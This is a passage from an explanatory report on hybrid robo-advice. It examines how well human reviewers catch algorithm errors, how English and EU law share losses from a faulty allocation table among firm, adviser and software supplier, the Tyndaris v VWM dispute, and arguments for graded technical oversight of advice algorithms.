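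This reply is convincing if the firm would test its algorithm just as carefully without reviewers, but much weaker if the firm tests less because reviewers approve the recommendations. An adviser's review is a poor substitute for comparing the live table with the approved one. There seems to be no good evidence on how often firms reduce testing for this reason. Green would accept human oversight backed by evidence, which an advisory firm can produce with seeded-error tests. His criticism therefore applies mainly to firms that have never checked whether their reviewers catch errors.

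### When review works better

Reviewers are most useful when they know something the algorithm does not. An adviser may learn from a phone call that a client is ill, expects an inheritance or has misunderstood a question about risk. The German bankers had no such information. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments may explain this. For hybrid advice, the result suggests letting the algorithm calculate the allocation while the adviser concentrates on the client's circumstances.

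Reviewers also need enough time to use what they know. The German bankers spent about a minute on each of their ten loans. That may be enough to consider seven facts about a loan, but it would not be enough to question a client about contradictory answers. The experiment did not test whether more time would have helped. Lower caseloads give advisers more time per client, but the argument for them is based more on arithmetic than on experiments with advisers.

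A low error rate makes errors harder for reviewers to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw wrong suggestions in 30% of cases, so that experiment may understate how often reviewers miss rarer faults. As an advice algorithm improves, its reviewers will see fewer errors and may become worse at spotting them. A firm could respond by sending reviewers more of the cases most likely to be wrong, such as those of clients with short time horizons and large equity holdings. Cutting the caseload alone would not fix the problem, because the share of faulty cases would stay the same.

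Authority to refuse matters because an adviser who notices a fault but cannot change or stop the portfolio has not protected the client. None of the studies above compared advisers who could refuse with those who could not. Firms should make refusing about as easy as approving. If rejecting a proposal means writing a report and missing a daily target, even an adviser with full authority will be tempted to let doubtful cases through.

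Feedback may be the most neglected condition. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included experimental conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, they and the AI did worse together than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they received both, the estimated effect was positive (*g* = 0.30), though the true effect could be zero. No experiment had varied feedback directly, so the difference may have other causes.

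Investment returns are poor feedback on suitability because they are slow, noisy and sometimes misleading. If shares rise, the adviser who approved the faulty 80% portfolio has a happy client and no reason to be more careful next time. A firm can give better feedback by telling advisers soon after each seeded error whether they caught it and what the right portfolio was. It could do the same when an adviser changes a sound proposal for no good reason, which would help advisers learn when to accept the algorithm's proposals.

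## How should the loss be shared among the firm, the adviser and the supplier?

The firm in the invented example has paid the client £20,000 and wants some of it back. It can turn to the supplier, its insurer and, at least in theory, the reviewing adviser. How much it recovers depends largely on contracts it signed before anyone knew about the fault.

### Claiming from the supplier

In English law, a firm that has compensated a client for a loss can seek a contribution from anyone else who is liable for the same damage. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the court orders whatever share is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility, from nothing up to the full amount. But the other party must have been liable to the client, and a supplier often isn't. It has no contract with the client, and since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a negligence claim for purely financial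 loss has generally required that the defendant took on some responsibility toward the person who lost the money. A supplier the client has never heard of probably did not take on that responsibility.

The firm therefore has to rely mostly on its contract with the supplier. A good contract includes an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the firm for certain losses, such as client claims caused by software errors. But most software contracts cap the supplier's liability, often at a multiple of the annual fee. Suppose the firm pays £60,000 a year for its tool and the cap is twice that. If the supplier were entirely to blame for the £4 million loss, the firm would recover £120,000, or 3% of the total.

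English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on a supplier's liability. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), an error in a supplier's software overstated a council's population, so the council set its local tax too low. The Court of Appeal would not let the supplier rely on a £100,000 cap. The council had lost far more than that, and the supplier had ample insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), however, the same court upheld a cap that two experienced companies had negotiated. A court is therefore likely to uphold a supplier's cap against an advisory firm that took legal advice before signing.

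The firm may also run out of time to sue the supplier. It normally has six years to sue for breach of contract, from the date the supplier delivered the faulty table. The ombudsman can accept some complaints after that if the client only recently had reason to know about the problem. The firm could then have to pay a client after its own claim against the supplier has expired. An indemnity from the supplier can avoid this, because the time limit usually starts only when the firm becomes liable to pay.

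Outsourcing rules do not move the loss to the supplier. Under Article 31 of the EU regulation that contains the suitability rules, a firm that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for its regulatory duties. It must also be able to supervise the supplier and obtain the relevant data. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for financial firms since January 2025, takes the same approach to technology suppliers. These rules can still help the firm recover its money from the supplier, because the data the firm is entitled to may be the only proof that the supplier caused the fault.

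### Claiming from the adviser or the insurer

An employer can in principle recover its loss from a careless employee. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), where a lorry driver had injured his father, who worked for the same company. British insurers later agreed not to use this right except in cases of collusion or deliberate misconduct, and employers seldom use it either. A careless adviser is more likely to lose a bonus or a job than to have to repay the firm.

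Self-employed advisers are in a weaker position, because their contracts may require them to repay the firm for claims they cause. But no adviser could repay £4 million, so requiring repayment is mainly a way to make advisers careful.

Professional indemnity insurance covers claims for negligent advice. How much it pays can depend on whether the 200 claims count as one. Suppose the firm's policy has an excess of £5,000 per claim, which the firm pays itself, and a limit of £2 million per claim. If the claims are separate, the firm pays 200 × £5,000, or £1 million, and the insurer pays the remaining £3 million. If they count as a single claim, the insurer pays only £2 million and the firm pays the other £2 million.

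In *Lloyds TSB v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance* (2003), the House of Lords considered whether many customers' claims could be combined under an insurance policy. TSB companies had paid more than £100 million to about 22,000 customers over badly sold pensions. Their policy had an excess of £1 million per claim, and every customer's claim was far smaller. The companies argued that all the claims came from one failure to train their staff, but the court held that the policy's wording did not allow them to combine the claims. A faulty table is a more direct common cause than poor training, so a court might decide differently, but much would depend on the wording.

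Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) predicted that insurers would drive AI testing standards by making them a condition of cover. Some insurers have instead begun to exclude AI losses from professional policies. A firm that adds a language model to its service could lose part of its cover without noticing.

### Tyndaris v VWM

The best-known lawsuit over an automated investment system never produced a ruling on who was liable. In 2017 Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor, met Raffaele Costa, whose company Tyndaris was about to offer a fund run entirely by AI. According to Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*, the Austrian company 42.cx had developed the system, a supercomputer named K1. It was meant to read news and social media, gauge investors' mood, predict the movement of US stock futures and send orders to a broker. Li's company,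 VWM, wanted no human intervention, to remove emotion and bias.

K1 began trading for VWM in December 2017 and eventually managed $2.5 billion, $250 million of it Li's own cash and the rest borrowed. It lost about $22 million in two months, which was less than 1% of the amount under management but almost 9% of Li's cash. Of that loss, $20.5 million came on 14 February 2018, according to Bloomberg's *'Captain Magic' Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*.

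VWM stopped the trading, and Tyndaris sued it in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. Its lawyers argued that a system as sophisticated as Costa had described would not have triggered the stop-loss order (an automatic instruction to sell at a set price) that led to the February loss. The parties also disputed how thoroughly Tyndaris had tested K1 on past data. Tyndaris denied exaggerating K1's abilities and, as Financial Advisor reported, said it had never guaranteed a profit.

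According to Simmons & Simmons, the court filings also raised the questions of how much human intervention was appropriate and whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent manager. The trial was due in 2020, but the law firm Collyer Bristow reports that the parties settled that May, so the court decided none of these questions.

Even with a judgment, the case would have been an imperfect guide to hybrid advice, because Li was a wealthy investor using borrowed money and the service had no reviewing adviser. It is most useful as an example of a claim based mainly on what the seller had said about the system, which is easier to prove than what happened inside it. An advisory firm could bring a similar claim against its supplier. If the supplier's demonstration or test results were misleading, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 generally requires the supplier to prove that it had reasonable grounds to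 believe what it said. VWM claimed against Tyndaris, which had sold it the service, and not against 42.cx. Simmons & Simmons noted that customers can hold a manager accountable for a system it only licensed, and doubted that a court would soon accept the defence that "the computer did it".

### Why product liability law does not help

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Even if a robo-adviser is defective, the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to a recital, "pure economic loss" does not by itself lead to liability under the directive.

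The £200,000 client's loss is purely economic, because the client still owns every share the firm bought and the shares have only fallen in price. If the app had wiped the client's personal files, the directive might cover the cost of recovering them, but it would not cover the £20,000 loss. The advisory firm can't claim under the directive either, because it compensates only natural persons. The previous directive, from 1985, and the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also do not cover purely economic losses.

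The usual justification for this limit is that one defect can cause financial losses to a huge number of people, and that contracts and professional duties deal with such losses better. This is fairly convincing in the case of the client, who has a claim against the firm, but less so in the case of a small firm that had to accept the supplier's standard liability cap.

The proposed AI Liability Directive could have covered some financial losses, because it would have supported claims under national fault-based law. The Commission formally withdrew it in a notice published on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* attributes the withdrawal to the Commission's view that governments were unlikely to agree. The proposal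 would probably have helped advice clients little, because its disclosure rules covered only high-risk AI and the EU's AI Act does not list investment advice as high-risk.

American law on suppliers is also unsettled. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a paper on legal research tools, notes that the lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its content, whichever tool drafted it, and that courts have no settled product liability doctrine for the tools. It suggests that product liability claims against suppliers might find support in *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York court allowed claims about an algorithm's design to proceed. That case concerned a teenager's death, however, and American courts are usually much more reluctant to apply product liability to financial losses.

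The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has concluded that existing law in the UK can deal with losses caused by AI, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*. The government may still change the rules, since Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 UK Dispute Trends* lists liability for harm caused by AI among the subjects of government consultations.

### Gao's scheme: the people behind the algorithm

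Gao (2020), in *Hephaestus and Talos*, proposed a way to decide which people owe an adviser's duties when an algorithm gives the advice. Gao was writing about Chinese law, but the problem is general. Rules for advisers assume that a human talks to the client, and an algorithm can't take over that person's duties because it has no legal personality, no independent intentions and no property to pay damages with.

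Gao starts with the operator, the firm that provides the service. The operator uses the algorithm as its "long arm" to reach clients, much as the owner of a vending machine uses the machine to make sales. The operator therefore owes the client fiduciary duties. It also bears the remaining risk if the algorithm does something its designers did not expect.

The scheme then looks at individuals:

| Person | Status | Main duty |
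|---|---|---|
| Financial professional who supplies the decision model | Adviser, with fiduciary duties | Anticipate the needs of many different clients and changing markets |
| Financial professional who oversees the algorithm at the operator | Adviser, with fiduciary duties | Check the output and step in when it falls short |
| Manager at the operator | Fiduciary | Supervise those who oversee the algorithm |
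| Programmer or maintenance technician | Assistant, without fiduciary duties | Be competent and avoid causing harm deliberately or carelessly |

The professionals who supply the model count as advisers because they set its assumptions, main parameters and allocation logic in advance, and the algorithm applies their judgement to every client. Their duty of care differs from that of an ordinary adviser, who studies one client at a time. It also includes avoiding a model so uniform that many clients make the same trades at once, which could destabilise the market.

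Gao would apply an ordinary negligence standard but make the fiduciary prove that it was not at fault. A longer Chinese version, Gao's *智能投资顾问模式中的主体识别和义务设定* (2018), sets out the results:

| Did the fiduciary control the algorithm to the industry's standard? | Did it take proper care to find and correct harmful results? | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | Partial |
| No | Yes | Partial |
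| No | No | Full |

The 2020 version allows partial liability only in the second row. The Chinese version also proposes compulsory insurance and perhaps a compensation fund for losses where no one is at fault. It notes that a firm that has paid a client can then claim against the individual who broke the duty.

In the invented example, the firm would be fully liable because it never compared the live table with the approved one and did not find the fault itself. If a financial professional at the supplier had designed the mapping, that person would also owe duties to the client. This would be a change from English law, because the firm could then seek a contribution from that person. A programmer who had typed the wrong number would be liable only for carelessness.

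Professionals and programmers may be hard to tell apart. In a system that learns from data, the engineer who chooses what it optimises may shape the allocation more than any financial professional, but might count as an assistant. Partial liability is also worse for clients than the full responsibility that Article 54(1) places on the firm. A client whose firm was 50% liable would recover £10,000 and bear the other half of the loss, unless insurance or a fund covered it.

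Scott MacKillop of First Ascent, an American investment firm, proposed in ThinkAdvisor that the adviser should remain responsible to the client, while the supplier would owe a fiduciary duty to the adviser's firm instead. He would still require suppliers of ready-made portfolios to register with the regulator, but not those that provide only calculators and similar tools. This is simpler for the client than Gao's scheme, but the firm would depend even more on its contract with the supplier. If that contract caps damages at £120,000, the fiduciary duty would give the firm little protection.

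### Beckers and Teubner's three regimes

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, argued that no single rule suits every algorithm, because different uses create different risks. They proposed three regimes:

| Regime | When it applies | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Principal-agent liability | Someone delegates a task to an algorithm, which makes a wrongful decision that no programmer could foresee or explain | The user of the algorithm alone |
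| Enterprise liability | People and algorithms work so closely that nobody can attribute the decision to either | The network behind the decision, usually starting with the producer |
| Fund liability | Many connected algorithms cause harm together, as in a sudden market crash | A fund financed by the industry |

Beckers and Teubner use the Tyndaris dispute to illustrate the first regime. K1 would count as an agent of the company that used it, so the company would be liable if K1 breached its contractual duties to the investor. They call the stop-loss order unlawful, but no court found that it was. They also say that current law leaves such an investor without compensation if every human involved took proper care. That gap is narrower in retail advice, because a firm must meet the suitability rules whether it uses a person or a machine.

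Hybrid advice would not automatically fall under enterprise liability, despite its name. In the invented example, the firm's records would show that the table produced the 80% portfolio and the adviser approved it, so their contributions can be separated. The table is also easy to explain, which takes it outside principal-agent liability. Ordinary fault rules would therefore apply. Enterprise liability suits a service in which an adviser and a language model revise a portfolio together over several rounds and nobody can tell afterwards who settled on 80%.

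In such a case, the producer would normally pay first and then recover from the others according to their "network share", which depends on how much each benefited from and controlled the arrangement. If another company coordinates the whole network through contracts, that company pays first. In hybrid advice, it would often be the advisory firm.

There is no formula for combining benefit and control, and the weight given to each greatly affects the supplier's share. Suppose the client pays the firm £2,000 a year and £200 of that goes to the supplier, which has about 60% of the control over the allocation. On a £20,000 loss, the supplier's share would be £2,000 based on benefit alone, £12,000 based on control alone and £7,000 if the two had equal weight. Firms and suppliers would probably litigate the weights, or set them by contract, which is what they do already.

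### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

In the 1970s, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested placing a loss on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution next time.

The example firm has two ways to prevent the loss. It could spend £50,000 to test the mapping, correct it and release it again. Or it could give each client's file 15 more minutes of review, which at £80 an hour costs £200,000. Suppose the extra time raises the share of faulty portfolios that reviewers catch from 30% to 60%. (These costs and detection rates are invented too.)

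| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented | Loss prevented per £1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the mapping | £50,000 | £4 million | £80 |
| 15 more minutes of review | £200,000 | £1.2 million | £6 |

The £4 million is the loss if reviewers catch nothing. If they already catch 30%, the repair prevents the remaining £2.8 million, which is still £56 for every £1 spent on it.

These figures rely on hindsight, since nobody knew before launch that the table was wrong. The firm should compare the cost of each precaution with the chance of a fault multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent. Since *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which Gao also cites, American judges have used a similar calculation to decide what counts as negligence. Testing and repair at £50,000 is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 1.25% (£50,000 ÷ £4 million). Extra review is worthwhile for this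 purpose only if the chance is above about 17% (£200,000 ÷ £1.2 million).

Extra review can also protect clients whose adviser ignored an important fact, which repairing the table cannot do. Once the table is correct, the extra review would cover its cost if it prevented ten other £20,000 losses, or one for every 1,000 clients.

Whether the firm or the supplier can avoid the loss more cheaply depends on where the fault began. If the supplier's code corrupts a correct table, one £50,000 repair might protect 20 firms that use the same tool, at £2,500 each, while separate testing by every firm would cost £1 million. If the firm sent the supplier the wrong numbers, the supplier may have no way to know, but the firm could find the mistake by checking its own approved table.

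The cheapest-avoider test assumes that one party should take the precaution, when often more than one should. If the supplier always paid, firms would have less reason to check what they buy. The test also takes no account of who can afford to pay, so it could place the loss on a small supplier that goes bankrupt after the first claim.

### Dividing one £20,000 claim

Three versions of the same loss show how the split could change. In each, the client ends up with an unsuitable 80% in equities, and the firm first pays the client the full £20,000.

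In the first version, a supplier's update corrupts the table, and the adviser approves the result after a brief look. The supplier caused the fault and could have fixed it at the lowest cost. The firm never compared the live table with the approved one, and the adviser could see that the client needed the money in four years.

In the second case, the table is correct. The questionnaire records a time horizon of 15 years, for which 80% would be suitable. The client then tells the adviser by phone that the money is for a house in four years, but the adviser does not update the record. The supplier's tool worked properly with the information it had. The firm bears some responsibility because it gave the adviser 2.4 minutes per file.

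In the third case, the algorithm correctly proposes 40% shares, but the adviser raises this to 80% without a good reason. The firm's software lets the adviser do this without a second signature.

A reasonable division might be:

| What went wrong | Firm | Adviser | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fault | £6,000 | £2,000 | £12,000 |
| Client fact the adviser ignored | £8,000 | £12,000 | £0 |
| Wrong override | £4,000 | £16,000 | £0 |

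The amounts are illustrative, and another judge could easily choose different ones. They are based on a self-employed adviser who has agreed to pay for their own mistakes. If the adviser were an employee, the firm would normally pay the adviser's share as well as its own, making £8,000 in the first version and £20,000 in each of the other two.

The supplier's £12,000 also depends on the contract. Its share for all 200 clients would be £2.4 million, but the £120,000 cap would limit the firm's recovery to £600 per client. If the supplier promised only to take reasonable care, an English court may reduce the firm's damages because the firm was careless too, but it generally can't do so if the supplier guaranteed that the live table would match the approved one.

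Small changes in the facts can change a party's share by thousands of pounds. In the first version, the adviser should pay nothing if the table had been wrong by only one row and the adviser had no copy of it. In the second version, an adviser who had warned the firm in writing about the 2.4 minutes would have a good argument for paying less.

### Fault, strict liability and missing logs

Dividing the loss this way requires proof of what happened. If no one saved the algorithm's original proposal, the file shows only an 80% portfolio with the adviser's approval, so the first and third versions look the same. The supplier would then blame an override, while the adviser would blame the table.

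Under fault liability, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. This is fair to a firm that tested its system well, but it can leave a client uncompensated for a loss caused by an error nobody could reasonably have found. Under strict firm liability, the firm pays whenever an unsuitable recommendation causes a loss, however careful it was. A middle option is to keep fault liability but presume a party was at fault if it cannot produce logs it should have kept. The party can still avoid liability by proving in some other way that it took care.

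| Situation | Fault liability | Strict firm liability | Fault presumed if logs are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody compared the live and approved tables | Firm pays | Firm pays | Firm pays |
| No reasonable test would have found the fault, and the logs are complete | Client bears the loss | Firm pays | Client bears the loss |
| The firm did not save the original proposal | Client may fail to prove fault | Firm pays | Firm pays unless it proves it took care |

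Beckers and Teubner object that strict liability would "open the floodgates", because the firm would pay for every loss the algorithm caused, whether or not the algorithm acted lawfully. This objection is strong against a rule that covers all losses, but not against one limited to unsuitable advice, because clients would still bear ordinary market losses.

Lightbourne (2017), in *Algorithms & Fiduciaries*, considered holding the firm liable for its algorithm as an employer is liable for its staff. The firm would nearly always pay, but it might avoid liability if someone had hacked the algorithm or if the algorithm had redesigned itself so thoroughly that people no longer blamed the firm. Strict liability would remove both exceptions, which matters to clients because they can't protect themselves against a hacked system. But it would also raise the firm's insurance costs, and the firm would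 probably pass some of these on in fees.

Strict liability determines who pays the client, but not how the loss is then shared. A presumption based on missing records is more useful for sharing the loss, because each company controls different records. The firm can save the client's answers, the algorithm's original proposal and any override, while the supplier can save every version of its code and tables. If the supplier could not show which table was in use on the day of the advice, a court would presume that the supplier's update caused the fault. If the firm could not show what the algorithm had proposed, the court would presume an override.

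Under a similar rule in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce. Firms and suppliers could write a version of this rule into their contracts without waiting for legislation. Saving a proposal costs almost nothing, so a firm that loses a claim because it didn't save one would have little reason to complain. If both companies have lost their records, the two presumptions conflict, and the contract would need a default split, such as half each. The cap also needs an exception for missing records. Otherwise, a supplier facing a £2.4 million share could delete its old tables and still pay no more than £120,000.

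## Why might a service dominated by its algorithm need stricter technical oversight?

Regulators can supervise hybrid advice by checking advisers' qualifications, their conduct and the files they sign. They can also apply technical oversight to the algorithm, through testing, documentation, monitoring, change control and audit. Under graded supervision, a firm faces more technical oversight as its algorithm determines more of the advice, especially the core allocation decision.

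Four arguments support tightening technical oversight as the algorithm's role grows. First, one fault in an algorithm can affect many clients at once. Second, no one independently judges the model's advice before the client receives it. Third, rules on advisers' training and conduct have no one to apply to when software gives the advice. Fourth, an opaque model makes the cause of a bad recommendation hard to find. The first argument is the strongest, and the others need more qualification.

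### One fault, 10,000 clients

Suppose a firm has 10,000 clients and each has a 2% chance of receiving an unsuitable portfolio. On average, 200 clients will receive one, whether human advisers or an algorithm make the mistakes. But the actual number can differ much more from 200 if the errors have a common cause.

If the errors are independent, like an adviser's occasional slip, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14. If the only possible error is a shared fault that has a 2% chance of existing and would affect every client, the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 1,400. The table adds the avoidable loss of £20,000 per client from the invented example.

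| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unsuitable portfolios | 200 | 200 |
| Standard deviation | 14 | 1,400 |
| Average avoidable loss | £4 million | £4 million |
| Likely outcomes | £3.5 million to £4.5 million, about 95% of the time | Nothing, 98% of the time; £200 million, 2% of the time |

A firm can plan for a loss of about £4 million, but few advisory firms could pay £200 million. The UK's compensation scheme would probably cover these clients, because each has lost less than the scheme's £85,000 limit. But other financial firms fund the scheme through levies, so they would be paying for a fault they had no part in.

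Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two clients' errors raises the standard deviation to about 141, ten times the figure for independent errors.

Baker and Dellaert make the same argument without the arithmetic in *Regulating Robo Advice Across the Financial Services Industry*. They compare a hotel concierge who recommends bad restaurants with Google doing the same. Even if concierges are just as bad on average, their mistakes differ, while a fault at Google affects tourists in every town. Baker is a law professor who co-founded a company that makes automated insurance advisers, and Dellaert is a marketing professor on the supervisory board of a large online insurance broker, so neither is hostile to the technology.

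A shared fault can also extend beyond one firm. Mills warns that firms relying on the same models may behave similarly, and that no single firm could see the problem building up. Advice that is sound for each client can also cause harm when many clients follow it. Baker and Dellaert give the example of a navigation app that sends every driver down the fastest road until it jams. The investment equivalent would be thousands of portfolios selling the same funds on the same day, which an adviser reviewing one client's file could not notice.

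However, scale also makes oversight cheaper per client. If testing and repairing a table costs £50,000, as in the earlier example, that is £5 for each of 10,000 clients. A shared fault is also easier to find. When every portfolio is wrong, any file a supervisor opens will contain the fault, whereas a random sample of 50 files has only a 64% chance of including any of the independent errors. Baker and Dellaert conclude that the benefits of learning to assess these systems almost certainly exceed the costs.

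### Does a reviewer provide independent judgement?

In a fully automated service, nobody looks at the portfolio before the client does. A hybrid service has an adviser who does, but they may have little independent judgement to add if they see only the algorithm's proposal and the client answers it is based on. At Vanguard's hybrid service, a client's portfolio hardly depended on which adviser they had.

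Reviewers can be much more useful for catching a shared fault than for catching isolated errors, because a single report can lead the firm to correct every affected portfolio. Suppose an adviser has only a 1% chance of noticing and reporting the fault in any one file. After advisers have reviewed 300 faulty files, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them has reported it. Ten advisers who each review 50 such files a day would reach that point within the first day.

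That calculation assumes that each file gives an adviser a new chance to notice the fault. If all ten advisers trust the tool for the same reason, they will all miss the same fault, and will be no more likely to notice it in the three-hundredth file than in the first. Even if an adviser reports the fault, the firm still has to act on the report. Review therefore weakens the case for technical oversight when faults are obvious and advisers have someone to tell, but only slightly when faults are subtle.

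### Rules written for people

According to Baker and Dellaert, financial regulators have three main tools for dealing with advisers and brokers: licensing and education, disclosure and anti-fraud rules, and standards of conduct such as fiduciary duty. Licensing is the hardest to apply to software because its exams test people. Passing one shows that an adviser knows about investments, but it isn't evidence that the software's lookup table is right. A firm could employ only well-qualified advisers and comply with every training rule while its software recommends portfolios with 80% in shares to the wrong clients. Kara Stein, then an SEC commissioner, said in 2015 that most of the laws on investment advisers assumed a human on the phone or across the table.

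But some existing rules still apply when an algorithm gives the advice. The firm is responsible for suitability whether or not a person is involved, and the UK's rules already require assessment tools to be fit for purpose. The bigger problem is that a supervisor trained to inspect advisers may be unable to tell whether a tool meets that standard. Baker and Dellaert identify four parts of a robo-adviser that supervisors must learn to assess. The examples in the last column apply their list to hybrid advice.

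| Part | What a supervisor must be able to judge | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matching algorithm | Whether the model makes sense, works as its designers describe and ignores what each product pays the firm | The table matches a cautious score to an 80% share portfolio |
| Client and product data | Whether the data are accurate and complete, and whether gaps in them favour the firm | The tool leaves out cheaper funds because it has no data on them |
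| Choice architecture (how the service presents options) | Whether the order, number or wording of options steers people badly | The screen makes approving easy and choosing another portfolio hard |
| Information technology | Whether the system is secure and stable | An update corrupts the table |

To judge the algorithm, a supervisor would ask for an explanation of the model and the data behind it, the outcomes it is designed to produce, its results on difficult cases and the alternatives its designers rejected. The supervisor would also compare what the firm tells clients about the algorithm with what it tells the regulator. Baker and Dellaert add that people who have never worked with data tend to overestimate its quality, so an inexperienced supervisor may accept a firm's assurances too easily. They recommend that regulators hire or train experts in data science, computer science, behavioural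 economics and psychology before deciding what rules to write.

They also suspect that the handoff from software to a person gives firms a good opportunity to take advantage of clients. For example, the software might recommend a cheap fund, and the adviser might then promote an expensive one. They would have the firm record both the automated recommendation and what the client bought, and explain any pattern in the differences. They knew of no research on hybrid services when they wrote, so this was a plausible guess. If they are right, a hybrid service needs a check that a fully automated one does not, and total oversight would not always rise with automation.

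### When the cause is hard to see

When an algorithm is opaque, it is harder to find out why a recommendation was wrong, and therefore which other clients have the same problem. Mills expects this to get worse as connected AI systems at firms and their suppliers contribute to the same advice. Baker and Dellaert note that machine-learning programs find patterns that predict an outcome without explaining it, and that even the programs' creators often cannot interpret the result. Around 2016, Baker and Dellaert believed that most or all robo-advisers still relied mainly on rules that a person could explain and question.

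How opaque a model is depends on its type, not on how much it decides. A five-row table can determine every client's allocation and still be transparent. A language model that only summarises client meetings for an adviser has much less influence, but nobody may be able to explain why it left out a client's plan to buy a house in four years. Opacity is therefore a reason for stricter oversight of models that are hard to explain, whatever their degree of automation.

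Good records can make up for some of this opacity. Baker and Dellaert suggest storing the inputs, the algorithm, the screens and the outcome for every client, like the "black boxes" proposed for self-driving cars.

### Where UK rules come under strain

Mills rated how well several UK regimes would cope at each of the five levels of autonomy, from level 1, where a person uses AI as a tool, to level 5, where AI acts and a person monitors it. Four of the regimes bear on hybrid advice:

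| Regime | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure point |
| Consumer Duty | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure point |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Works | More complex | Pressure point | Firms may avoid regulation |
| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | Pressure point | Possible failure across the system |

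The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty have the same ratings for different reasons. A senior manager remains accountable at every level, but at level 5 would probably struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control over the system. Under the Consumer Duty, firms have difficulty proving what happened to clients. At level 4 it becomes harder to show that a client understood and consented to the service, and at level 5 a single consent may not be enough for a system that keeps making decisions. Both regimes become harder to apply between levels 3 and 4, where most hybrid advice falls.

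The advice boundary determines whether a service counts as regulated advice, so it comes under strain one level earlier. At level 3, a general-purpose chatbot that makes personal recommendations may already resemble an adviser while remaining outside the rules. This is less of a problem for a hybrid firm, which is already authorised to give advice, but it matters for competition. Mills found that firms complained that they could not offer personalised help that unregulated AI platforms could offer freely.

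Operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep important services running, has the worst rating at the lowest levels. Even at level 1, many firms depend on the same few AI providers. The operational resilience row is the closest to the shared-fault argument, and it suggests that the danger begins well before the algorithm dominates the service.

These ratings are judgements based on 140 written submissions and meetings with firms, consumer groups and regulators. Mills did not measure how often firms at each level broke the rules. Mills also thinks more explainable models and better ways to check them could relieve some of the strain on senior managers.

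The review recommends keeping the existing framework, rather than creating a separate rulebook for each level, and making the FCA's expectations "proportionate to the level of autonomy and risk". Under this mild form of graded supervision, a firm's duty would stay the same, but it would have to provide more evidence as autonomy rises. The FCA has so far preferred technology-neutral rules. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, told a parliamentary committee that it did not intend to introduce prescriptive AI rules, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services turning principles into practice*. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) reports that firms like this approach but have struggled to work out how the existing rules apply to new uses of AI.

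### Should an algorithm meet a higher standard than a person?

An algorithm is in some ways easier to trust than an adviser. A fixed table always gives the same answer to the same facts, and a tester can run thousands of hypothetical clients through it overnight. Baker and Dellaert cite research in which even simple algorithms regularly outperformed people at similar tasks. They warn regulators against holding automated advisers to a higher standard than human ones, at least while automated advice has a small market share.

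A good objection to demanding near-perfection from software is that it can delay tools that already make fewer mistakes than human advisers. Suppose a tool gives 1% of clients an unsuitable portfolio and the advisers it would replace do so for 5%. If a regulator blocks the tool until its error rate falls to 0.1%, 400 more of every 10,000 clients will have an unsuitable portfolio in the meantime.

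A regulator can hold algorithms and human advisers to the same standard, that the portfolio must suit the client, and still check them differently. An algorithm that is easy to test is safer only if someone tests it. Baker and Dellaert admit that they "stacked the deck" by comparing human advisers with a well-designed robo-adviser. They do not assume that real robo-advisers will be well designed, because the firms that build or buy them have the same financial incentives as firms that employ human advisers.

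Human advisers also make systematic errors. The Canadian advisers who favoured expensive funds gave similar advice to client after client. Suppose that 50 advisers have 200 clients each, and that each adviser has a 2% chance of holding a mistaken belief that makes all 200 portfolios unsuitable. The average is again 200 unsuitable portfolios, but the standard deviation is 198. That is 14 times the figure for independent errors, but a seventh of the figure for one fault shared by everyone. If the firm taught all 50 advisers the same mistaken belief, the result could be as bad as a software fault. At TSB, about 22,000 customers had claims over pensions that were badly sold without an algorithm. Supervisors should therefore look for common causes of error in firms that rely on people too.

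### The token human

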